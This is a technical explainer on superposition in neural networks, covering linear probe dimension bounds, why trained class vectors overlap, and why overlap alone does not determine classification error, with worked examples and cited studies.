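An error below 0.5 is enough to distinguish an absent concept (0) from a present one (1). For a million concepts and ε = 0.5, the formula gives about 230 dimensions for k = 1 and about 22,700 for k = 10. Ten times as many active concepts need a hundred times as many dimensions, because each overlap has to be ten times smaller and the number required grows with the inverse square of the overlap.

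A better construction could not improve much on the k² factor. Garg and colleagues prove that linear reading needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) × log(m/k) dimensions, provided that m is large enough relative to k. Crowded representation vectors can still be read accurately, so the proof uses the m × m table of products bᵢ · aⱼ, which describes how every probe responds to every concept.

The diagonal of this table must be close to 1, because each probe has to detect its own concept. The rank of the table, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most d. By Alon's theorem, a table with a diagonal of 1s and very small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) concepts must therefore contain a pair with interference above ε/k.

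The concepts form a network, with a point for each concept and a line between any two that interfere this strongly. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of lines in a network where every group of points of a given size contains at least one line. This minimum is so high that some probe must respond strongly to at least 2k other concepts. At least k of those responses have the same sign. If k concepts that produce these same-sign responses are the only ones active, their interference adds up to more than ε, which contradicts the guarantee.

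The same lower bound holds for probes with a bias and a ReLU that only have to detect whether a concept is present. A ReLU never reverses the order of its inputs, so it cannot separate two readings that a threshold on the linear reading could not. This is compatible with the toy model because the ReLU helps there mainly on inputs with a single active concept, while the theorem covers every combination of k active concepts.

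The k² requirement comes from linear storage as well as linear reading. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) studies search systems in which a query vector must have a positive dot product with the vectors of the k relevant documents and a negative one with all the others. The query corresponds to a hidden state and the documents to linear probes with a threshold, but each query vector can be chosen freely for its set of documents and need not be a sum of fixed vectors. About k log(m/k) dimensions are then necessary and sufficient for a margin close to the best possible, which is about 1/(2√k) for unit vectors. A deep network could avoid the k² requirement if its earlier layers computed such a hidden state, but the theorem proves only that suitable vectors exist.

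### Typical combinations are much easier

The bound of 22,700 dimensions covers the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. A million concepts can form about 3 × 10⁵³ sets of ten, and most produce far less interference. If the signs are random, k contributions of typical size 1/√d partly cancel, and their sum has a typical size of √(k/d), so interference grows with √k instead of k.

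Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turns this into a guarantee for a fixed set of k active concepts and randomly drawn vectors. If the hidden state contains no other noise, every reading is within ε with probability at least 1 − δ as long as

d ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2m/δ)

For a million concepts with ten active, an error of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1 percent, Vompa's formula gives about 1,530 dimensions, compared with 22,700 from the worst-case formula. The failure rate is an average over random draws, so at least one arrangement of the vectors must work for 99 percent of all sets of ten concepts at full strength. In 4,096 dimensions, Vompa's formula allows 26 active concepts and the worst-case formula allows four.

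The saving depends on the directions being random and unrelated to which concepts occur together. Trained networks can violate this condition in ways that help or hurt. Similar vectors for "Christmas" and "December" help when the two occur together, but they could mislead a probe on a text about Christmas in July. Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative.

One of Vompa's experiments suggests that linear reading misses some information in a real model. The experiment replaced each hidden state of the language model Qwen3-4B with a sum of at most 32 learned directions and let the model continue from there. Selecting the directions in a single linear step raised the model's loss by 0.100, from 1.983. Selecting them one at a time, and subtracting each before looking for the next, raised it by only 0.041. But another iterative method, which adjusts all 32 together, was no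 better than the single step and became worse with more iterations. Each method also learned its own set of directions, so the reading procedure may not explain the whole difference.

### One right class or many right labels

A classifier with one true class per input is an easy version of the case k = 1, because the head only has to give the true class the highest logit and does not have to recover any strength. If all class vectors have length 1, the biases are zero, and the hidden state points along the true class's vector, then the true class gets the highest logit as long as its overlap with every other class is below 1, as with the hundred classes on a circle.

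A bank of yes/no probes can use the same vectors with a threshold of 0.5. With one concept active at strength 1, the probes make no mistakes only if every overlap is below 0.5. If any ten concepts can be active together, the size of the overlaps guarantees correct answers only when every overlap is below 0.05. An overlap of 0.3 between two vectors could therefore be harmless in a softmax head but cause errors in a bank of probes when several concepts are active.

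Of course, real hidden states also vary within a class, and high overlap leaves a smaller lead to absorb the variation. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, measured how much accuracy this costs by narrowing the layer before the head. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes:

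| Network | Dimensions | Mean absolute overlap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 0.12 | 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 0.60 | 94.5% |
| Vision transformer | 10 | 0.12 | 89.3% |
| Vision transformer | 2 | 0.61 | 58.7% |

The overlaps are close to those of a simplex (0.11) and of ten vectors spaced evenly around a circle (0.61). In the ResNet-50, accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points when the overlap was five times as large. In the vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, it fell by more than 30 points with almost the same overlaps. The mean overlap in the head therefore cannot explain the difference between the two networks. How tightly the earlier layers cluster each class's hidden states also matters, and the narrow layer may have made the transformer harder to train.

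A bank of probes may also be unable to produce some combinations of labels. Three yes/no probes without biases in two dimensions divide the plane with three lines through the origin. The lines create at most six sectors, so at least two of the eight combinations of answers never occur. Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023), in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, found the same problem in a classifier that assigns 8,921 medical codes to hospital records from 50-dimensional hidden states. For one test record, no hidden state could make the classifier output exactly the seven correct codes. In softmax heads, by contrast, classes that can never get the highest score are rare.

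Grivas, Vergari and Lopez prove that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to make every combination of up to k labels reachable, if the weights have a suitable form, such as a particular table of sines and cosines. No record in their medical data has more than 80 codes, so 161 dimensions would be enough. However, a reachable combination can still be unreliable if its margin is too small. For a million labels with up to ten active, Bangachev and colleagues analyse a 21-dimensional construction whose guaranteed margin is below 10⁻¹²⁶. The best possible margin in any number of dimensions is about 0.16. If the construction's actual margin were near the guaranteed one, a rounding error in the hidden state could change the labels.

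## Why trained class vectors overlap

Two randomly placed class vectors have an overlap of about 1/√d, or 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. Crowding, the shortage of room when there are more concepts than dimensions, therefore produces many small overlaps. These are unrelated to meaning, so "cat" is as likely to overlap with "Tuesday" as with "dog". Class vectors also overlap when their classes share features. Cats and dogs both have fur and four legs, so much of the same evidence in the hidden state counts towards either class, and training gives both class vectors a component that responds to it. Overlaps between related classes can be far larger than random ones, and can arise even when there are fewer classes than dimensions.

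### Comparing overlaps with chance

One can tell chance overlap from overlap with another cause by comparing the class vectors with an equal number of random vectors in the same number of dimensions. Among 50,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, only about 0.2 of the 1.25 billion pairs are expected to have an absolute overlap above 0.1, so a pair of class vectors at 0.3 needs an explanation other than chance. But among 100 random vectors in 50 dimensions, about 160 of the 4,950 pairs exceed 0.3, so an overlap of 0.3 in a classifier of that size is weak evidence of another cause.

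The shape of the distribution of overlaps also helps identify their cause. In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, the overlaps of the frequent concepts usually varied much less from pair to pair than those of random vectors, which suggests that training packed the vectors evenly. Shared content makes overlaps vary more, adding a long tail of large positive values. If the whole distribution is well above zero, as Guha found in many language models, nearly all the vectors have a component in common, which is of little use for identifying related tokens.

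A large overlap doesn't prove shared content, however. The concepts in Liu and colleagues' toy model occur independently, yet training pushed the rare ones so close together that their mean squared overlap was near 1 in some runs. A second baseline addresses this problem by keeping the vectors but shuffling their names. This changes only which meanings go with which overlaps and leaves the distribution of overlaps unchanged.

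*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) applied this baseline to the class vectors of Gemma 2B, a small Google language model. The paper took its categories from WordNet, a database that files each noun under a broader one. Its theory starts from the observation that words close together in WordNet appear near each other more often in text. The theory predicts that, after a component common to all words for organisms, the main direction of variation among them separates animals from plants, and the next ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Across many WordNet categories, Gemma's class vectors matched such predictions much better than the same vectors with shuffled names.

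Meaningful overlaps can also be small. The curve that Nava and Wyart fitted for organisms implies an overlap of 0.29 between a word and the next broader one (bird and animal), 0.08 between bird and fish, and 0.007 between bird and flower. Random vectors in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions typically overlap by 0.022. In a large vocabulary, some unrelated pairs would reach 0.08 by chance, so only a consistent pattern over many pairs shows that overlaps this small reflect meaning.

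*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) studied directions that stand for scales on which people rate words. It found that the cosine between two directions had a correlation of 0.76 with the correlation between people's ratings on the two scales. Many pairs had a cosine below 0.05, and many others had a cosine between 0.1 and 0.3.

### How training produces a shared component

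In a softmax head, each training example changes the class vector wᵢ by

η (tᵢ − pᵢ) h

where η is the learning rate, pᵢ is the probability the head gave to class i, and tᵢ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. An image of a cat therefore moves cat's vector towards the hidden state and dog's vector away from it. On this image the two vectors receive opposite corrections, so it may seem odd that they end up overlapping. The overlap comes from the contrast with the other classes.

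Suppose a head without biases has four classes, and every image of a class produces the same hidden state:

| Class | Animal (+) or vehicle (−) | Cat (+) or dog (−) | Car (+) or truck (−) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| car | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| truck | −3 | 0 | −1 |

All weights start at zero, so each class has a probability of ¼. Training on one image of each class adds ¾ of cat's hidden state to cat's vector and subtracts ¼ of each of the other three, all multiplied by η. The four hidden states add up to zero, so cat's vector equals η times cat's hidden state. With η = 0.1, cat's vector becomes (0.3, 0.1, 0) and dog's becomes (0.3, −0.1, 0). Their overlap is (0.09 − 0.01) / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.8.

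In general, when each class has the same number of examples, the first step moves each class vector in the direction from the average of all hidden states to the average for its own class. The cat and dog vectors share a large component because both classes differ from vehicles in the same way. If cat and dog were the only classes, the same step would give their vectors an overlap of −1.

When two vectors share a component of length s and have opposite components of length t, their overlap is (s² − t²) / (s² + t²). The cat and dog vectors in the three-class head, (4, 3, 0) and (3, 4, 0), are (3.5, 3.5, 0) plus and minus (0.5, −0.5, 0). The shared component is seven times as long as the opposite ones, so the overlap is 0.96.

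The overlap shrinks as training continues. After the first step, the head assigns a cat image probabilities of 47 percent for cat, 39 percent for dog and 7 percent for each vehicle. Most of the remaining error is between cat and dog, and the corrections from cat and dog images largely cancel in the animal component. The second step adds (0.085, 0.091, 0) to cat's vector, and the overlap falls to 0.60. By the eighth step it is slightly negative.

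A high overlap therefore lasts only if something limits the growth of the individual parts, such as stopping training early or using weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. Strong weight decay keeps the probabilities near ¼, where the corrections are almost the same as in the first step, so the overlap stays near 0.8. Real networks also adjust their hidden states as they learn, so we can only find out what happens to their overlaps by measuring them.

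In a language model, the class vectors of different words share components because the words follow some of the same contexts. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, describe the training text as a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. They enter 1 if the word ever follows the context and 0 if it doesn't, then subtract each column's average. Words that follow the same contexts have similar rows. In their theory, the main components of this table approximately determine the directions of the class vectors.

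They illustrate this with sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is ...", completed with plant and animal names. The largest component separates animals from plants, and the second separates mammals from other animals. In a simplified version of training with squared error, a network learns the larger components faster, much as the four-class head learned "animal" before "cat". The theory assumes that training can set the hidden states freely and that there are at least as many dimensions as words. Each word could therefore have had its own dimension, so crowding cannot cause these overlaps.

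### Does superposition explain where the vectors lie?

In 2024, Jake Mendel argued in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that crowding is not the only source of overlap, because how well a network works depends on which set of nearly orthogonal directions it uses for its concepts. The post concerns sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list. These directions are estimates of representation vectors, not class vectors, but the question of whether crowding alone explains overlap applies to both.

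Mendel's main evidence is that the days of the week lie on a circle in the right order. High overlaps among the days would be less surprising, since the days are related, but the simple superposition hypothesis does not explain their order. Two-dimensional maps of the learned directions also contain many meaningful groups. If a list of the concepts and the inputs that activate them described everything important, these maps should look like random noise.

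Later measurements support the observation. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that directions active on the same texts also lie close together, far more than random placement would predict. Mendel left open whether the remedy was several separate explanations, an addition to superposition, or a theory that replaces it.

The post allows for a more sophisticated version of the hypothesis, in which the correlations between concepts determine everything important about their positions. In a comment, Adam Scherlis agreed with Mendel's argument but objected that this version was "giving the entire game away", because the full set of correlations is nearly equivalent to the vectors themselves. The dot products between all pairs of vectors determine the whole arrangement, apart from rotations and reflections, so taking the correlations as given leaves little to explain.

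Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) partly answer this objection in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, where they find that the correlations follow a simple rule. How often two months appear near each other, relative to how common each is, depends almost entirely on the time between them, so one curve can replace the 66 separate figures for the pairs of months. They prove that word vectors learned from such statistics form a circle, and they find the same shape inside large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including one that accounts for the circle of fifths among musical chords.

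Two words can end up in related positions without appearing together. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from statistics for the English Wikipedia, and the months' 1,000-dimensional word vectors still formed a circle in the correct order. Other seasonal words supplied the missing information, since "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" more often near "August". The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, could not supply it.

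### When interference helps

The work on months explains where the arrangement comes from, but not why a crowded network can work despite the interference. Suppose two words always appear together and share a single dimension, each with the vector 0.71. When both are present, the hidden state is 1.41 and the reading for each word is 1, which is correct, even though half of it is interference from the other word. The overlap of 1 does no harm unless one word appears alone, in which case both readings would be 0.5.

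Prieto and colleagues, in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tested whether this happens with real text. They divided Wikipedia articles into chunks of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk. They then trained a network of the same kind as Elhage and colleagues' toy model, but with a few hundred to a thousand dimensions, to compress each list of words and restore it. The training set had 1.6 million chunks, and the test set had another 180,000.

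When "Christmas" appeared alone, its reading was only 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" and "day" supplied much of the rest. In 81 percent of the test chunks that contained "Christmas", interference from other words brought its reading closer to 1. The network also had to avoid false readings for "Christmas" when "December" appeared without it. When a text mentioned all twelve months, their contributions nearly cancelled. A negative bias and the ReLU removed most of the remaining false readings. The drawback was a weak reading when "Christmas" appeared in an unusual context.

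Weight decay encouraged the vectors to cluster. Without it, a network with 200 dimensions grouped its vectors into clear clusters such as verbs, names and sports, but the clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions. Adding weight decay at 800 dimensions brought them back. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to the lengths of the vectors. A network that stores 10,000 words separately and filters out the interference needs each vector to have a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. A network that relies entirely on correlations needs a total of only 800, one for each dimension. Weight decay penalises the larger total more, so it favours relying on correlations.

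In these networks, the overlaps follow correlations in the data more closely when there are fewer dimensions. In a smaller experiment with 12 artificial "months", the network arranged the vectors in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it used pairs of opposite vectors, and with twelve it made all the vectors orthogonal, although the data were just as correlated. A softmax head can give related classes a high overlap even when it has room to avoid it. The four-class head above did this with cat and dog early in training, although it had enough dimensions to avoid positive overlaps: four vectors in three dimensions can point to the corners of a tetrahedron.

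A concept's vector can also have a meaningful position even if the network can't read the concept reliably. Words whose readings explained less than 30 percent of their variance still fell into sensible clusters. The network had learned their topics without storing enough information to identify the words reliably.

This result shows that a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions and still arrange them by meaning, so superposition can still explain storage. But correlations determine the arrangement, which Mendel said superposition left out. Correlations don't explain every case either. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to give the compass direction from one American city to another. Every pair of cities occurred together equally often, yet the network's vectors contained a map, because coordinates are useful for the task. Accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent when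 they kept only the vector directions that encoded the coordinates, and to 22 percent when they removed only those directions.

### Orthogonality needs a baseline too

Claims that vectors do *not* overlap can be just as misleading. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) proposed that a language model represents a category such as mammal as the vector for animal plus an orthogonal refinement. The animal vector should then be orthogonal to the difference between the mammal and animal vectors, and in Gemma the two were nearly orthogonal.

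Critics repeated the analysis on emotions and on lists of random words, and found right angles there too, even between sadness and joy. They pointed out that random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. The method also begins by whitening the class vectors, rescaling the space so that the vocabulary spreads equally in every direction. This tends to remove overlaps whether or not they carry meaning. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* reports that whitening made word vectors agree less well with human ratings.

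Park's team replied that sadness and joy, measured directly, had an overlap of 0.22. A positive value is plausible for these opposites because both are emotions. The team also added several baselines, which show why the choice of comparison matters. Suppose the vectors for a supposed parent category and its child, p and c, are unrelated, orthogonal and of length 1. Then p · (c − p) = −1, and c − p has length 1.41, so the cosine is −0.71. The value expected by chance in this test is therefore −0.71 rather than 0. Replacing the true parents with random ones moved the result well away from zero, so the near-orthogonality of random vectors alone could not explain the original finding.

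Another baseline produced right angles even from random lists of words. For example, a "parent" list might contain six random words (dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond) and a "child" list the first three. Each list's vector is the average of its words' vectors. If the word vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, the parent vector's dot product with the child vector is 1/6, and so is its dot product with itself. The parent vector is therefore orthogonal to the difference between the two vectors, simply because the child's words are also on the parent's list. Park's team removed this effect by estimating the vectors from separately drawn samples of words. After that change, only the real categories still gave right angles.

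Nava and Wyart confirmed this for Gemma, again using separate samples and comparing against shuffled parents. Vectors they computed only from their co-occurrence curve were also nearly orthogonal. The near-orthogonality in Gemma is therefore more than an artefact, but it doesn't require a special mechanism for storing hierarchies.

The result may not extend to vectors estimated from hidden states. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applied the test to mathematical concepts in two language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The cosine was −0.67 to −0.68 for true parents and −0.70 for unrelated concepts. If the vectors have equal lengths, the overlap is 0.08 to 0.10 between a concept and its parent, and 0.02 between unrelated concepts.

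## When overlap leads to a mistake

A classifier can label an example of class i as class j only if j's logit exceeds i's. How far i is ahead of j depends on the hidden state:

zᵢ − zⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h + (bᵢ − bⱼ)

This is i's lead over j. The lead depends on the class vectors only through their difference, and their overlap does not appear in it. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) use this difference to define the border between two classes in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. Adding the same vector to every class vector would change the overlaps but leave every border unchanged.

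### The margin-to-noise ratio

The hidden state varies from one cat image to the next, and so does cat's lead over dog. Suppose that the hidden states of class i follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) in d dimensions. It has a mean μᵢ and a covariance matrix Σᵢ, a d × d table that records how much each entry varies and how strongly each pair of entries varies together. Any weighted sum of the entries then follows an ordinary bell curve, and the lead is such a sum plus a constant. Writing v for wᵢ − wⱼ and c for bᵢ − bⱼ, the lead has mean v · μᵢ + c and variance vᵀΣᵢv. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the margin-to-noise ratio:

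r = (v · μᵢ + c) / √(vᵀΣᵢv)

Class j outscores class i when the lead is negative, which means that it has fallen more than r standard deviations below its mean. The chance of this is

P(zⱼ > zᵢ) = Φ(−r)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The chance is 50 percent at r = 0, 16 percent at 1, 2.3 percent at 2 and 0.13 percent at 3.

The formula uses only one dimension, however many the hidden state has. In *New Bounds and Approximations for the Error of Linear Classifiers*, Rueda applies it to pairs of simulated classes. Each pair has two ratios because each class has its own mean and covariance. For a pair in 20 dimensions, the ratios were 0.43 and 0.49 and the error rate was 32 percent. For a pair in 200 dimensions, the ratios were 3.5 and 3.0 and the error rate was 0.08 percent.

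Take the head with the class vectors (4, 3, 0) for cat, (3, 4, 0) for dog and (4, −4, 7) for truck. Suppose that cat images have the mean hidden state (1, 0.5, 0) and that each entry varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. With zero biases, dog and truck then outscore cat equally often:

| Rival | Overlap with cat | Cat's vector minus rival's | Mean lead | Standard deviation | r | Chance of outscoring cat |
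|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.96 | (1, −1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.41 | 7.9% |
| truck | 0.09 | (0, 7, −7) | 3.5 | 2.47 | 1.41 | 7.9% |

The difference vector for truck is seven times as long as the one for dog, but this multiplies both the lead and its noise by seven, so their ratio doesn't change. Two class vectors of equal length L and overlap ρ differ by a vector of length L√(2(1 − ρ)), so a high overlap shortens the difference vector and likewise shrinks the lead and the noise by the same factor. The ratio therefore depends on the direction of the difference vector, which the overlap doesn't determine.

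A classifier is more sensitive to its biases when its class vectors are nearly parallel. A bias difference of c moves the border between two classes by c/‖v‖, where v is the difference between their vectors. For class vectors of length 1, a bias difference of 0.1 moves the border by 0.07 if the overlap is 0 and by 0.5 if it is 0.98.

The direction matters because noise can be much larger in some directions than in others. If the first two entries of the hidden state have a correlation of 0.9, most of their noise cancels when dog's score is subtracted from cat's, and dog outscores cat on only 0.0004 percent of cat images. Truck still outscores cat on 7.9 percent, although its overlap with cat is a tenth of dog's.

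### Beating every other class

Pearce and colleagues note that the border between two classes matters only where one of them has the highest logit of all. An input from class i can therefore have a higher logit for j than for i without being classified as j, so Φ(−r) is an upper limit on the rate at which i is confused with j. The total error rate for i is at least the largest Φ(−r) among its rival classes and at most the sum of Φ(−r) over all of them.

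The pairwise rate can be high even when the confusion is zero. Suppose a classifier has no biases, and one class has the vector (1, 0), which lies inside the convex hull of the other class vectors. That class can never have the highest score, but it still outscores a class with the vector (4, 0) whenever the first entry of the hidden state is negative.

### When overlap does fix the error rate

Overlap determines the pairwise error rate if four conditions hold:

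- The mean hidden state of every class is the same positive multiple of its class vector.
- All class vectors have the same length, L.
- All biases are equal.
- The noise is the same in every direction and for every class, with standard deviation σ.

If the class means lie at distance R from the origin, i's lead over j has mean LR(1 − ρ) and standard deviation σL√(2(1 − ρ)). Dividing one by the other gives

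r = (R/σ) √((1 − ρ)/2)

A higher overlap now always means a lower ratio and more errors. How many more depends on R/σ, the distance of the means from the origin in noise units:

| Overlap | r at distance 4 | Pairwise error at distance 4 | Pairwise error at distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 0.2% | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.3% | 0.00003% |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 19% | 1.3% |
| 0.98 | 0.40 | 34% | 16% |

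Within one such network, class pairs can be ranked correctly by error rate using their overlap. Calculating the error rates themselves also requires R/σ, and overlap can't be used to compare two networks.

Even here, the total error rate can be much higher than the pairwise rate. With 1,000 mutually orthogonal classes at distance 4, each rival outscores the true class on 0.2 percent of examples, but the classifier mislabels just under a quarter of examples. These errors are spread over 999 rivals, so the classifier chooses any given rival on about 0.024 percent of examples, a tenth of the pairwise rate.

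Evidence on whether real networks meet the conditions comes from Pearce and colleagues, who examined the heads of several image classifiers. They found small biases and class vectors of similar length. For most training images, the hidden state pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector for the image's class. In classifiers with many classes, the vectors of related classes, such as dog breeds, had weak positive overlaps.

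Assuming equal noise in every direction is less realistic. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, studied image networks trained without labels. During training, the variation along the line between two class means fell sharply, while a great deal remained in other directions. They divided the variance along that line by the squared distance between the means. Averaged over pairs of classes, the result fell from between 0.5 and 2 to between about 0.03 and 0.12. For a border halfway between the means, this means the margin-to-noise ratio rose from roughly 0.4–0.7 to 1.4–2.8.

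Conditions that hold on the training data can fail on new data even when the class vectors stay the same. Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, gave a vision transformer photographs with heavy artificial noise. On average, the hidden state of a noisy photograph had a cosine of −0.44 with that of the clean original. Subtracting the noisy photographs' mean hidden state from each noisy photograph's hidden state raised the average to 0.49. On a benchmark with 15 kinds of image corruption, this correction increased accuracy from 55.6 to 59.2 percent, using a batch of only 64 images to estimate the mean. The correction doesn't change the class vectors, and therefore doesn't change their overlaps. It has the same effect on the logits as adjusting the biases.

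The earlier layers can also adapt to an awkward set of class vectors. Pearce and colleagues fixed the class vectors of a small network in several arrangements before training the rest of it on three classes of handwritten digit. In one arrangement, two vectors pointed in opposite directions and the third was at right angles to both. The network reached a test accuracy of about 99.5 percent with every arrangement. But this task is very easy. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment with cats, dogs, automobiles and trucks, the arrangement changed accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

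### Two counterexamples

Two classes can have nearly parallel vectors and still rarely be confused. Suppose classes A and B have the class vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), and that these are also their mean hidden states. Their overlap is 99/101, or about 0.98. The vectors differ only in the second entry, so A's score minus B's is twice the second entry of the hidden state. If that entry has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, then on examples of A the score difference has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The mean is 10 standard deviations above zero, so B outscores A in fewer than one in 10²³ examples of A.

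The noise in the first entry doesn't affect the error rate. If it is also 0.1, all four conditions hold, and the classes are easy to tell apart because their means lie 100 noise units from the origin. If it is 5, the noise is no longer equal in every direction, but the classes are just as easy to tell apart.

The result also does not depend much on the bell curve. Luthra and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance and limits the chance of falling at least r standard deviations below the mean to 1/(1 + r²). For a ratio of 10, this limit is just under 1 percent. At lower ratios, the guarantee is much weaker than the bell-curve figure. For a ratio of 2, the limit is 20 percent, compared with 2.3 percent under the bell curve.

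Classes with orthogonal vectors can still be confused. Suppose the class vectors and means are both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the overlap is 0, and each entry has a standard deviation of 1. The lead then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, which gives a ratio of 0.71 and an error rate of 24 percent. All four conditions hold here too, but the error rate is high because each mean is only one standard deviation from the origin.

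These two cases come from different networks, but both can occur in a single head. Suppose we add a third entry of 0 to A and B, and add a class C whose class vector and mean are both (0, 0, 10). For all three classes, the noise is 5 in the first and third entries and 0.1 in the second. The classifier then labels 7.7 percent of A's examples as C, even though A and C have an overlap of 0. It labels practically none as B, which has an overlap of 0.98 with A. Ranking B and C by their overlap with A would therefore give the wrong order for how often A's examples are mistaken for each.

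The same head shows how a third class can make confusion between two classes lopsided. The classifier mislabels 7.9 percent of C's examples, half as A and half as B. It therefore mislabels 3.9 percent of C's examples as A, about half the rate at which it mislabels A's examples as C.

### Mahalanobis distance

What could replace overlap as a measure of how hard two classes are to separate? If all classes are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, linear discriminant analysis gives the textbook answer. The lecture notes Carnegie Mellon's *Linear Classification* derive the classifier with the lowest possible error rate for this case. It is a linear head with

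wₖ = Σ⁻¹μₖ
bₖ = −½ μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ + log πₖ

where πₖ is the frequency of class k. The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the hidden states vary a lot. For two equally frequent classes, putting these weights into the formula for r gives r = D/2, where

D² = (μᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μᵢ − μⱼ)

D is the Mahalanobis distance between the means, which measures their separation in units of the noise. It is 20 for the near-parallel classes (10, 1) and (10, −1) and 1.41 for the orthogonal classes (1, 0) and (0, 1). Unlike overlap, it doesn't depend on how far the means lie from the origin. For every other linear head on the same hidden states, the two ratios of a pair, one in each direction, also add up to at most D.

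The bell-curve formula works well on real hidden states. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, tested a version of it on pairs of objects from ImageNet21k, a large collection of photographs. Their classifier averaged a trained ResNet-50's hidden states for one, two or five example images of each object, then assigned each new image to the object with the nearer average. They predicted its error rate from the distance between the two objects' clusters of hidden states, the clusters' relative sizes, the number of dimensions in which they vary, and how much they vary along the line between their centres. The predictions closely matched the measured error rates.

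### What near-parallel vectors do guarantee

High overlap limits how confidently a classifier can choose between two classes. The size of a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so for class vectors of equal length L, equal biases and overlap ρ,

|zᵢ − zⱼ| ≤ L ‖h‖ √(2(1 − ρ))

If class vectors have length 1 and the hidden state has length 10, the logits of two classes can differ by up to 14 when their overlap is 0, but by at most 2 when it is 0.98. A gap of 2 makes one class 7.4 times as probable as the other, so neither can have a probability above 88 percent.

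The bound applies equally in both directions, so it doesn't restrict which class scores higher. In the near-parallel counterexample, A leads by about 2 on its own examples. The classifier gives A a probability of about 88 percent on them and is right almost every time.

If the biases are equal, a longer hidden state widens the gaps between class scores without changing any label, as with the hundred classes on a circle. Pearce and colleagues point out that doubling its length has the same effect on the probabilities as halving the softmax temperature. If the class vectors also have equal lengths, the network picks the class whose vector makes the smallest angle with the hidden state. Murphy and colleagues prove this for an idealised fully trained network. The label therefore depends on the angle between each class vector and the hidden state, not on the angle between two class vectors.

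Some heads use cosines as scores, setting all vector lengths to 1 and multiplying each cosine by a fixed scale. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) warns that margins before and after this multiplication are not interchangeable. At a scale of 30, for instance, a lead of 0.1 in cosine becomes a lead of 3 in logits.

### Why confusion is one-sided

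Overlap is the same in both directions, but the margin-to-noise ratio usually isn't. Consider two classes with the class vectors (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, means at (4, 0) and (0, 4), and a noise of 1 in each entry. The following changes all leave the overlap at 0:

| Change | A labelled as B | B labelled as A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| B's class vector is twice as long | 3.7% | 0.02% |
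| B's bias is higher by 1 | 1.7% | 0.02% |
| A's noise is twice as large | 7.9% | 0.23% |

Unequal class frequencies have a similar effect, because the best classifier takes them into account. Linear discriminant analysis does this by including log πₖ in the bias for class k, and Stanford's *Linear Discriminant Analysis (LDA)* estimates πₖ as the share of training examples in that class. Suppose two classes, A and B, have a Mahalanobis distance of 2. If they are equally common, the classifier mislabels 16 percent of each. If A is nine times as common as B, A's bias rises by log 9, or 2.2, relative to B's. The classifier then labels 54 percent of B's examples as A, but only 1.8 percent of A's as B. This reduces the total error rate from 16 percent to 7 percent on data with the same frequencies, but would increase it to 28 percent on a test set with equal numbers of each class.

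Frequent classes also tend to have longer class vectors, which favours them further. *Improving Long-Tailed Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax and Metric Learning* (2025) describes several remedies, including dividing each class vector by its length. This division doesn't change the overlap between any two class vectors.

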